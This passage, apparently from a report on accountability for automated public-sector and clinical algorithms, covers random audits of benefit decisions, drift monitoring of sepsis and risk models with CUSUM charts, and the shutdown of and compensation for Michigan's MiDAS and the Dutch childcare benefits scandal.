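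The same formula gives about 390 flags for each method in the Amsterdam pilot proposed earlier, where the rates were 50% and 60%. For the Dutch benefits office, distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140 claims in each group. The suggested 300 in each would have had about a 98% chance of detecting the difference.

Appeals are a tempting shortcut because the agency already has the results. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 accused people shows the danger:

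| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong findings | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong findings | 300 | 60 |
| Appeals against correct findings | 100 | 60 |
| Share of appeals won | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong findings that stand | 200 | 440 |

The system treats both groups equally badly, but group B suffers more because most of its members never contest a wrong finding. Group A still looks worse off in the appeals. An agency should therefore publish the share of people in each group who appeal alongside the share who win.

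Comparisons by ethnicity or nationality also require data that many agencies avoid keeping, for good reason. In a random audit, investigators can instead ask the people in the sample for this information and keep the answers out of the system that makes the decisions. The American audit programme works much like this. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* reproduces the programme's forms, which record each claimant's date of birth, sex, ethnicity, education and citizenship.

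### A public body that checks people at random

The U.S. Department of Labor has required states to run the programme, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM), since 1987. It added denied claims in 2001, and its guidelines for 2025 still call for weekly random samples. The department's *Supporting Statement B* describes the method. Michigan and most other states investigate at least 480 paid claims a year, about nine a week, and 150 of each of three kinds of denial. Investigators check the claimant's wages, reason for losing the job, search for work and availability for work, and they contact employers directly.

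Because the number of claims changes from week to week, each week's result gets a weight. For denied claims the formula is

error rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ N_h × (x_h ÷ m_h)

where N is the total number of denials in the period, N_h the number in week h, m_h the number investigated that week and x_h the number found to be wrong. Suppose a state denies 1,000 claims in one week and 500 in the next, and checks 10 each time, finding one error and then three. The simple average is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The weighted rate is (1,000 × 0.1 + 500 × 0.3) ÷ 1,500, or about 17%, because the better week covered more people.

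In the year to June 2023, Michigan investigated 482 paid claims and estimated that 21.5% of the money was overpaid, with a margin of 4.1 points either way, and that only 2.6% was fraud. Delaware completed 37 cases and estimated 22% overpaid, with a margin of almost 17 points. Michigan's figures come from a decade after MiDAS's launch, and states define fraud differently, but they show that random checks can also estimate how much fraud there is without relying on an agency's software. If the software suddenly flags several times as much, the agency should investigate why.

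Michigan was already required to run this programme when it launched MiDAS. The agency therefore had trained investigators and a method for drawing weekly samples, yet it issued wrongful fraud findings for 22 months. One likely reason the programme didn't catch them is that it samples payments and denials, and a fraud finding about benefits paid a year or two earlier is not clearly either. Even if fraud findings counted as denials, a sample of 150 cases a year would have included few of them, because the category that covers unreported income also covers failing to look for work, refusing a job and many other issues. The agency needed a separate sample of only its fraud findings.

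BAM could also miss errors because its investigators apply the state's official written policies as well as the law. If a state's policy treats an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, an investigator who follows it could mark the finding as correct. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the American workers' rights organisation NELP, notes that the federal government uses the samples of denied claims to identify "system-wide problems". To find a problem caused by a state's policy, investigators have to compare each decision with the statute and the facts.

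The 930 cases a year in a state like Michigan take about 8,500 hours to investigate at the 2013 figure of 9.11 hours each, roughly the work of five people. In a 1991 pilot in four states, telephone interviews cost about half as much as in-person ones and revealed the same patterns of error. In three of the states, however, they found only 60% as much overpaid money. A phone call may be enough to test an accusation, since the accused person has good reason to produce payslips, but it is less likely to uncover undeclared income.

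The costs to claimants are harder to justify when nobody suspects them of anything. Few people would object to a random check of a fraud finding against them, because it may clear them. A random check of a paid claim can only confirm the payment, raise it or take money away. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns that claimants who don't answer in full may have their benefits interrupted. A random check could therefore penalize an honest person for not responding, as MiDAS did.

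The national results suggest that some states may already be counting a missing answer as an error. About 19% of claimants in the sample of paid claims did not complete the questionnaire. Investigators found errors in 25% of those cases, compared with 14% of cases where the claimant had answered. People with something to hide may be less willing to reply, which could also explain the gap. The Labor Department was drafting guidance on how to judge work search and reporting errors when a claimant does not respond.

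Investigators rarely need the claimant's reply. They completed about 97% of the paid cases, using agency records, employers and other sources when the claimant did not answer. An agency that picks people at random can therefore keep paying them during the check, send reminders, try the phone, and stop a benefit only on evidence that the person was not entitled to it. It should correct mistakes that hurt the claimant as readily as overpayments, as the American programme does for wrongly denied claims where the law allows. Random selection also spreads the checks evenly, whereas the Dutch model repeatedly selected poor, single and foreign parents.

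## Tracking change after launch

A random audit gives the error rate only for the weeks it covers. A system can pass in January and fail in April because of drift, even if nobody has changed the software. Drift is a change in the people, the data or the outcomes that makes a system less accurate than it was in testing.

### Three kinds of drift

The people an algorithm is used on can change after launch. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a city hospital that takes over rural practices and starts admitting patients unlike those it had before.

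Sometimes the people stay the same but staff or computers record them differently. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when new records software stored identical measurements in a slightly different way. Payment rules can have a similar effect. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model learned from billing records, so a change like that would have altered its label.

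The same data can also come to predict a different outcome. As more people took statins, which lower cholesterol, the predictions of a heart disease risk model stopped matching the number of people who fell ill. The Dutch benefits office caused a similar change in October 2019, when it stopped treating whole claims as unjustified because of small unpaid contributions.

Drift can build up slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

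### The sepsis alert in spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts. The committee that oversees the hospital's clinical AI made the decision after nurses reported too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital later turned the alerts back on, first with version 1 and then, in 2024, with version 2.

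Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' reports against alert counts. They used scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

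| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in alerts as a share of patients, because they removed many of the healthier patients. If nothing else had changed, and every patient who set off an alert had stayed, there would have been 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or ill in a different way.

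Nobody measured whether these alerts were less accurate. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. Pausing the alerts was reasonable either way, because nurses had no time for the extra ones.

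### What an operator can measure, and how soon

Counting alerts per 100 patients needs only the alert log and the number of patients, so a hospital can do it every day, and it would have clearly shown the change in 2020. But the count cannot reveal a fault when a programme always flags the same share of patients. The US Veterans Health Administration, for example, scores more than 5 million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several of its programmes use the top 10% of scores.

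An operator can also compare the model's inputs with those from a reference period. One measure is the standardised difference, which is the change in an average divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between patients). If the average temperature on a ward rises from 37.0 to 37.3 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.6, the standardised difference is 0.5. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) treated anything above 0.1 as a notable shift. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two distributions. *AEGIS*, a monitoring framework for medical AI tried on sepsis data, uses this test to calculate a drift score and raises an alarm when the score passes 0.90.

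Input checks are good at finding recording faults, such as a laboratory feed that stops sending results, but they cannot show whether a shift matters. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs in the veterans' model that had shifted between 2016 and 2020 or had a strong influence on the score. When they retrained the model without these inputs, its accuracy fell just as much as the original model's.

Once the number of cases is known, an operator can compare it with the number the model predicted. Adding up everyone's predicted risk gives the expected number, and dividing the observed number by it should give about 1. For the veterans' model, the figures that Kolla and colleagues report work out as follows:

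| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Patients with the outcome | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 1.0 |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0.8 |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.8 |

The ratio fell to 0.8 for the December 2019 scores. Their 90-day window closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun, so the pandemic probably explains only part of the drop.

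The most direct check is to recalculate the AUC, sensitivity and PPV, which requires the outcome for each patient. The PPV of the veterans' model fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,300 more false positives a year. Sensitivity stayed at about 48%. The PPV and the share of patients with the outcome both fell by about a fifth, so the model was ranking patients about as well as before. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, so monitoring it alone could have missed the problem.

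### The cumulative sum chart

Any of these measures goes up and down by chance from week to week, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one week's figure passes a fixed limit, but it is slow to notice small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly excesses, so a small change that persists eventually triggers the alarm. The formula is

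S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is the figure for week t, μ₀ is its normal level, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the alarm level. In a normal week x_t is below μ₀ + k, so the sum shrinks, but never below zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the change the operator wants to catch.

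The 24-hospital data provide a test. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the average was 9.0 alerts per 100 patients. To catch a rise of one alert per 100, the allowance is 0.5. The alarm level here is 5. The sum stays at zero for the first four weeks and then runs as follows:

| Week starting (days from first case) | Alerts per 100 patients | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
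| −28 | 9.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| −21 | 9.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| −14 | 9.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| −7 | 8.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 9.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 10.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 15.2 | +5.7 | 6.8 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm on day 20. If Michigan's alerts rose in line with the average, that alarm would have come at most about a week before the hospital's decision. The nurses noticed the problem nearly as quickly as the chart would have, which is a good reason to make complaints easy to submit. Finlayson and colleagues add that staff who report a problem should hear back about it.

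A fixed limit of 12 alerts per 100 patients would have caught this jump in the same week, but the chart detects small changes sooner. Suppose a single hospital's weekly figure has a standard deviation of 1 and its average rises from 9 to 10.5. The figure will pass 12 in only about 7% of weeks, so the fixed limit takes 15 weeks on average to raise an alarm. The chart takes about 6 weeks and gives slightly fewer false alarms.

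A second chart, with μ₀ − k − x_t in place of x_t − μ₀ − k, detects decreases. Nurses are unlikely to complain about alerts that never appear, so this chart can find faults that would probably go unreported. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of AI that reads chest X-rays, uses charts of this type to look for both too many and too few findings, after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

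### False alarms and late outcomes

Every alarm level is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. The average run length is the average number of weeks before the chart raises an alarm. With k at half a standard deviation, a standard approximation gives these values for a chart that looks for rises:

| Alarm level (standard deviations) | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Weeks to detect a rise of 2 |
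|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 4 |

These figures assume that each week's result is independent of the last, which is optimistic for a hospital because flu seasons and long stays link one week to the next. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A hospital that tracks five measures for each of 20 models has 100 charts, and even at the highest alarm level in the table it would get a false alarm about every nine weeks.

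An alarm should start an investigation, and staff should switch the system off immediately only if waiting could hurt someone. They can first check whether the records software, the patients or the treatment rules changed that week, then review a sample of recent alerts by hand.

Accuracy is harder to track when outcomes arrive late. A hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but the Veterans Health Administration has to wait 90 days for its outcomes, and a benefits agency may wait a year or more for an appeal decision. Until then, the operator can monitor only alert counts and inputs. It should calculate accuracy only after the full period has passed, because the outcomes that arrive first are not typical. Patients who go home after a day, for example, are healthier than those still in hospital.

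The operator also has to keep its logs until after the outcome is known. In the X-ray study, the software deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers could not re-analyse one site's data because they collected it too late.

### When a working alert looks wrong

Outcome data can mislead even when they arrive on time, because a successful alert may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, and doctors who act on the alerts prevent 30 of those 60 from deteriorating.

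| | If nobody saw the alerts | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 200 flagged patients | 60 | 30 |
| Cases among the 800 others | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 95% | 95% |

When a model's alerts lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the model can appear less accurate even though it hasn't changed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model that was saving lives. Retraining on the same records could be worse, since the new model would learn that patients like those who were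 flagged and treated usually do well.

The last row of the table does not change, because the alerts affect only the patients the model flags. An operator can therefore track the share of unflagged patients who stay well without any correction. Sensitivity and PPV need an estimate of the number of cases the alerts prevented:

true PPV = measured PPV + prevented cases ÷ flagged patients

true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases ÷ (observed cases + prevented cases)

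In the example, these give 15% + 30 ÷ 200 = 30% and 1 − 40 ÷ (70 + 30) = 60%. Ansari and colleagues estimate the prevented cases from how much the treatment reduces risk and how many more patients receive it than before launch. Their estimate requires data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can prove that the data are complete. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit Epic's model, which scores each patient repeatedly.

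How much this matters for sepsis alerts is uncertain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. However, only six of the 36 sepsis alert studies in a separate review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, assigned patients at random.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is, by prompting the orders that make a patient count as a case. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found steady sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, but version 1 had already been sending alerts in the earlier years. The study therefore shows that switching versions made little difference to the number of recorded cases, but not that alerts have no effect on it.

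### Silent running, withheld alerts and comparison by site

Silent running removes the problem, because an alert that nobody sees cannot change a patient's treatment. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after surgery, recommends it before launch to check whether data arrive on time, how many alerts staff would get and how accurate the model is on live patients. A hospital that switches off its alerts, as Michigan did, can also keep computing the scores and use the results to decide when to turn the alerts back on.

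Comparing two versions of a model fairly is harder while one is in use. In the 2026 study, version 1 ran silently beside version 2, so a flu season or a change in admissions could not favour either. But version 2's alerts influenced the outcomes used to judge both versions. Wong and colleagues write that running both silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

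Withholding alerts for a random share of patients gives a cleaner estimate of PPV. Based on Michigan's 2024 figures for version 2, about 1,500 visits a month would set off an alert at the 60% sensitivity threshold. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, it would take about five weeks to collect the 174 cases needed to estimate a PPV of 13% to within 5 percentage points. About 23 of those patients would have sepsis, and their doctors would have to notice it without the alert.

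Ansari and colleagues object that withholding an alert becomes unethical once it is part of standard care, because doing so may put patients at risk. That argument is strong if the alert has proved useful, but much weaker for a model like version 1, whose predictions before treatment began were no better than chance, according to Michigan's own researchers. Withholding is easier to justify for an agency that flags people for fraud checks, because a withheld flag spares someone an investigation.

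To avoid withholding the alert from individual patients, a health system can switch it on in some hospitals months before others and compare how outcomes change in each group. Hospitals differ too much to compare their results directly. In the 2026 study, for example, the sepsis rate ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. The change in outcomes would not prove whether the model is accurate, because staff may ignore good alerts or have no effective treatment to offer.

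Comparing sites works better for finding the cause of an alarm. If alerts rise everywhere at once, as they did across most large hospitals in 2020, the patients have probably changed. If they rise in only one hospital, staff should look for a local cause, such as a software update.

### What hospitals do now

Monitoring is common in American hospitals but far from universal. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive models, these shares had done each check on their own data for most or all of their models:

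| Check | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% |
| Bias | 53% |
| Monitoring after launch | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

The survey probably overstates how many hospitals would notice drift, because hospitals reported on themselves and a yearly look at the number of alerts might count as monitoring. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an earlier survey in which 61% of hospitals checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rates were lower in rural hospitals and those serving the poorest areas. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks, such as sepsis.

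*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor routinely. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant (2026), its standards include monitoring safety performance.

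A hospital without a statistician can chart weekly alerts per 100 patients in a spreadsheet. The chart needs eight weeks of normal figures, which the hospital can collect before launch by running the algorithm without showing its alerts to staff.

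## Stopping a system and repaying the people it harmed

Monitoring can show that a system is failing, but someone with the power to stop it has to act on the result. In Michigan and the Netherlands, insiders objected long before the systems were shut down, and many of the people harmed then waited years for compensation.

### Who knew in Michigan

Stephen Geskey, the agency lawyer who headed its policy group, testified that he had advised against the logic trees that produced the fraud findings, and that he repeated the advice when nothing changed. He wanted each finding to rest on substantial evidence. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not tell whether he had given this advice to Sharon Moffett-Massey, to her predecessor as director, or to both. He also gave conflicting accounts of whether he took over the policy group before or after MiDAS went live.

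Moffett-Massey received updates on the project every week or two and could approve any change to the system. She testified that she knew of no "issues" with MiDAS, despite the bad press. By her account, she ended the automated decisions because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Date uncertain | Geskey advises against the logic trees |
| 1 October 2013 | MiDAS goes live |
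| April 2014 | Moffett-Massey becomes director |
| Around August 2015 | She has the automated fraud decisions switched off after staff warnings |
| 4 September 2015 | A US Department of Labor official writes that every fraud finding needs a complete investigation and that an automated system may not make it |
| 11 September 2015 | Moffett-Massey replies that her staff found no such limit in the federal rules |
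| November 2015 | The department formally finds that the practice violated federal regulations |

Geskey drafted the agency's response to the November report. In it, the agency again denied that federal rules limited automated decisions. This does not necessarily contradict his earlier advice, since a lawyer could think the findings lacked evidence and still believe the rules allowed a computer to issue them.

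The staff warnings may not have been the only reason for the shutdown. The federal review began around 2015, and claimants filed a class action that year. The state auditor's reports appeared in 2016, too late to influence the decision.

The agency became less likely to repair the harm when it defended the practice after ending it, because an agency that considers its past decisions lawful has little reason to reopen them. Michigan finished reviewing its fraud findings in August 2017, two years after switching off the system.

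### Six years of warnings in the Netherlands

The Dutch benefits office received its first warning in 2013, the model's first year, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote a memo about one of the manual fraud investigations. She advised that the office had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme.

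Tips to the data protection authority in 2017 did not stop the model either. The office removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018 but kept running the model until November 2019, and formally ended it in July 2020.

In both countries, the early warnings went to people who were free to ignore them. Michigan's record does not show who received Geskey's advice. A dated register of objections, with a written answer to each, would at least have shown who knew about them.

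### Why some operators stopped within days

England's government dropped its calculated A-level grades four days after publishing them. Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment two days before the English results came out. Hundreds of thousands of English students received their grades on the same morning, and many could compare them with what their teachers expected. MiDAS claimants, by contrast, learned of their fraud findings one at a time, sometimes years later, and could not easily discover that thousands of others had received the same notices.

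England also had a replacement ready, since the exam boards already held a teacher's grade for every student. Similarly, the University of Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because its doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis without them. The hospital also had a committee with the authority to switch off the alerts, and nurses told the committee about the extra alerts.

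### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab asked researchers and civil society groups in several countries for examples of paused or cancelled systems, and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 systems and studied 12 in depth, interviewing 23 people.

More than half of the 61 cases were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare and benefits. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums classed as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition. Of the other 43, operators cancelled three during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after the systems were in use. Of those 31 cancellations, 17 followed media criticism and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge; some followed both.

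The study lists these reasons for all 61:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
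| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 reasons per system, so they cannot show which reason was decisive. Some categories are also broader than they sound. Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were city councils passing bans, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints. Doubts about effectiveness include political doubts, so operators in that category may not have measured any errors.

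Searching news reports for cases will find more systems that journalists had criticised, so the study probably overstates the importance of media coverage. Systems that operators dropped quietly are likely to be missing. Only one of the 61 cases was in health, although hospitals do sometimes switch off or replace alerts.

A collection of cancelled systems also cannot show how often such systems fail. The 61 cancellations would be 30% of the total if governments in these countries had used 200 automated systems, but 0.3% if they had used 20,000. Nobody knew the total, because most governments kept no public register. Even a complete register would give only the share of systems cancelled, which may differ from the share that failed because some bad systems stay in use and an operator may cancel a good one for political reasons.

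The study describes an orderly withdrawal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked independent outsiders to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and used their review in deciding to drop it.

### What stays in use after a withdrawal

Many withdrawals are only partial. Michigan kept the platform that MiDAS belonged to for another 11 years. In January 2024 the agency's director expected a replacement to be fully working in 2025 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The new system, MiUI, did not go live until 9 November 2026 (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026).

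The agency had good reason to keep the platform, because it depended on it to handle claims and switching it off entirely would have hurt people who were owed benefits. But the agency needed to check what the rest of the software still did with the fraud findings, above all whether it kept collecting money.

MiUI will need the same scrutiny. The agency wants it to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complex claims. Claimants can no longer use the old telephone line to certify that they are still eligible, or file a new claim by phone. Given its experience with MiDAS, the agency should count how many people stop responding after the change, and find out why before drawing any conclusions from their silence.

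The Dutch office removed the citizenship indicator, but this too was a partial withdrawal, since the model kept selecting foreign claimants far more often than Dutch ones for another year.

Hospitals may keep using an old version of a system after the supplier releases a new one. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model and more than 100 still used version 1, according to Epic's figures in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. That was almost three years after the release of version 2 and four years after the first Michigan study. Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. A hospital can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to report unfavourable test results from other customers and to set an end date for each replaced version.

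### Stopping the collection of money

Stopping a system from making new decisions does not cancel the debts it has already created. In Michigan, MiDAS mailed monthly notices, set up payment plans and started seizing tax refunds automatically. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told claimants who called to dispute a finding to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

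The agency kept taking money from Kristen Mendyk until July 2016, almost a year after it had switched off the automated decisions. From 2016, its bankruptcy staff assembled files without checking whether the fraud findings were valid and sent them to the attorney general's office, which could oppose the cancellation of a claimant's debt. Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, signed an admission of fraud in bankruptcy proceedings in March 2017, 19 months after the switch-off.

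An agency should pause collection as soon as it has serious doubts about a group of decisions, before it knows which ones are wrong. Suppose it is collecting $200 a month from each of 1,000 people, and 70% of the findings against them turn out to be wrong. During a six-month review it would take $840,000 from people who do not owe it and $360,000 from people who do. If it pauses, it can still collect most of the $360,000 later. The agency should also stop charging interest during the pause, or people whose findings are upheld will owe more because of its delay.

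The Dutch government extended the pause to other creditors, so creditors in the Netherlands could not collect from recognised victims for a year. The Ministry of Finance wrote in a letter of 3 July 2026 that it cannot impose the pause on creditors abroad, although it has reached an agreement with the Belgian government. About 1,700 parents in 45 countries outside the Netherlands were receiving support at that point, half of them in Belgium.

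### Finding the people affected

Michigan's unemployment agency already knew whom it had accused and what it had collected. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency counted about 40,000 people wrongly accused because of computer errors. For the class action, the agency worked with the claimants' lawyers on a list of everyone eligible and each person's losses.

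Claimants in the *Bauserman* class action had to file both a registration form and a claim form in April 2023, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023). The lawyers' website received 9,989 submissions, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. Just over 3,000 people qualified for payment, roughly 8% of those the Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had wrongly accused.

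The gap exists partly because the settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, which excluded anyone whose fraud finding the agency reversed before collecting any money. *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the state's announcement, adds that a 2019 ruling by the Michigan Supreme Court had reduced the number of people eligible. The ruling concerned a six-month deadline for notifying the state of a claim, which ran from the day the state took the money. Someone whose tax refund the state seized in spring 2014 would have had to give notice by that autumn, nearly a year before the agency stopped the automated decisions.

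An agency can use its own records to refund what it took, and ask for a claim form only from people who want more. Those claims need a form because the agency's records do not show that someone lost a home or a marriage. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* quotes the claimants' lawyer, Michael Pitt, as saying that people who had been through a traumatic event would get substantial extra compensation. After eight years, many people have moved, and a letter about the refund may never reach them.

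Dutch parents also had to apply for compensation. The compensation agency had assessed all of the applications, more than 69,000, by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The agency recognised 43,753 people as victims, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the state secretary's answers to questions from parliament's finance committee.

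The agency did a quick check first and then a full assessment. The quick check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, and another 92 were recognised after they objected. If the final decisions were right, the quick check had a sensitivity of only 66%. Failing it was less harmful than being flagged by a fraud model, because parents could still get a full assessment, but they had to wait longer for their money.

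### Reversing decisions one by one or in groups

An agency can review every decision separately or reverse a whole category at once. Individual review should be more accurate, but it can be slow, as it was in the Netherlands. A parent's file could run to more than a thousand pages, and staff had to redact it before releasing it, which took 91 days on average in 2025. At the end of that year, 8,703 objections were still open. Judges had ordered the Dutch agency 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it had missed that date in 14,083 cases, nearly four out of five. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, concluded that financial penalties for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive.

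Individual review did not settle who the real victims were, either. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's summary, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that help for real victims had been delayed. If the figure is right, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify, and the state paid those parents at least €600 million.

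The ministry called the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is partly about parents whose benefits the office stopped because they had not answered its letters. Staff later treated stopping a benefit without an individual assessment as a sign of bias against the parent. Mailing records can show that the office sent a standard letter, but the ministry argues that they cannot show whether or how the parent replied. It says only repeating the full assessment, including the parent's own account, could settle the matter. It has refused to repeat the assessments and will not ask anyone to repay.

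The ministry's point about the records is reasonable, since Michigan's cases show that an unanswered letter proves little. But its refusal means nobody will learn how many payments were mistaken. The ministry could have estimated the number by reassessing a random sample of a few hundred files, with a promise that the results would not affect those families. This would have cost far less than reopening 43,753 cases, though the promise might not have reassured parents who had been through the original investigations.

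Reversing decisions as a group is faster if a single rule caused the harm. Australia could identify the debts based on averaged income and cancel them together, as Michigan's agency did with findings based on unanswered questionnaires. Some guilty people benefit, but the agency has no evidence that would justify keeping the decisions against them. It can still investigate anyone it has other reasons to suspect.

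An agency can combine the two methods by first reversing all the decisions in the group and then offering individual assessment to anyone who wants more. To do that, it must have recorded which rule produced each decision.

### Payments in three countries

Michigan's $20 million settlement is the smallest of the three. The agency and the claimants' lawyers announced it in October 2022, seven years after the lawsuit began, and the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024. If more than 3,000 people share the money, they will receive an average of less than $6,700 each, before any legal fees. Pitt said that all members would receive more than they had lost. This compensation is separate from the reversals in the agency's 2017 review.

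The Netherlands paid every recognised victim at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that after their full assessment, and the average was €40,400. By the end of 2025, the main compensation had cost more than €1.7 billion, about a quarter of the €6.9 billion spent on the whole operation, which also includes help with debts and other support for families. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the operation.

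Compensation for losses above the standard amount, such as a lost business or home, takes the longest. More than 20,000 parents had applied for it by June 2026, and the ministry expected a total of about 26,000. The commission that originally handled these claims would have needed another 10 to 20 years, so the government moved parents to faster routes, one of which pays fixed sums for common kinds of loss. Parents who think the fixed sums are too low can ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show that the benefits office plausibly caused the loss.

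Even the faster routes are behind schedule. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH, a foundation that settles many of the claims, was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. In July it had about 7,250 requests, which would take until the summer of 2028 at 300 a month, even if no more arrived.

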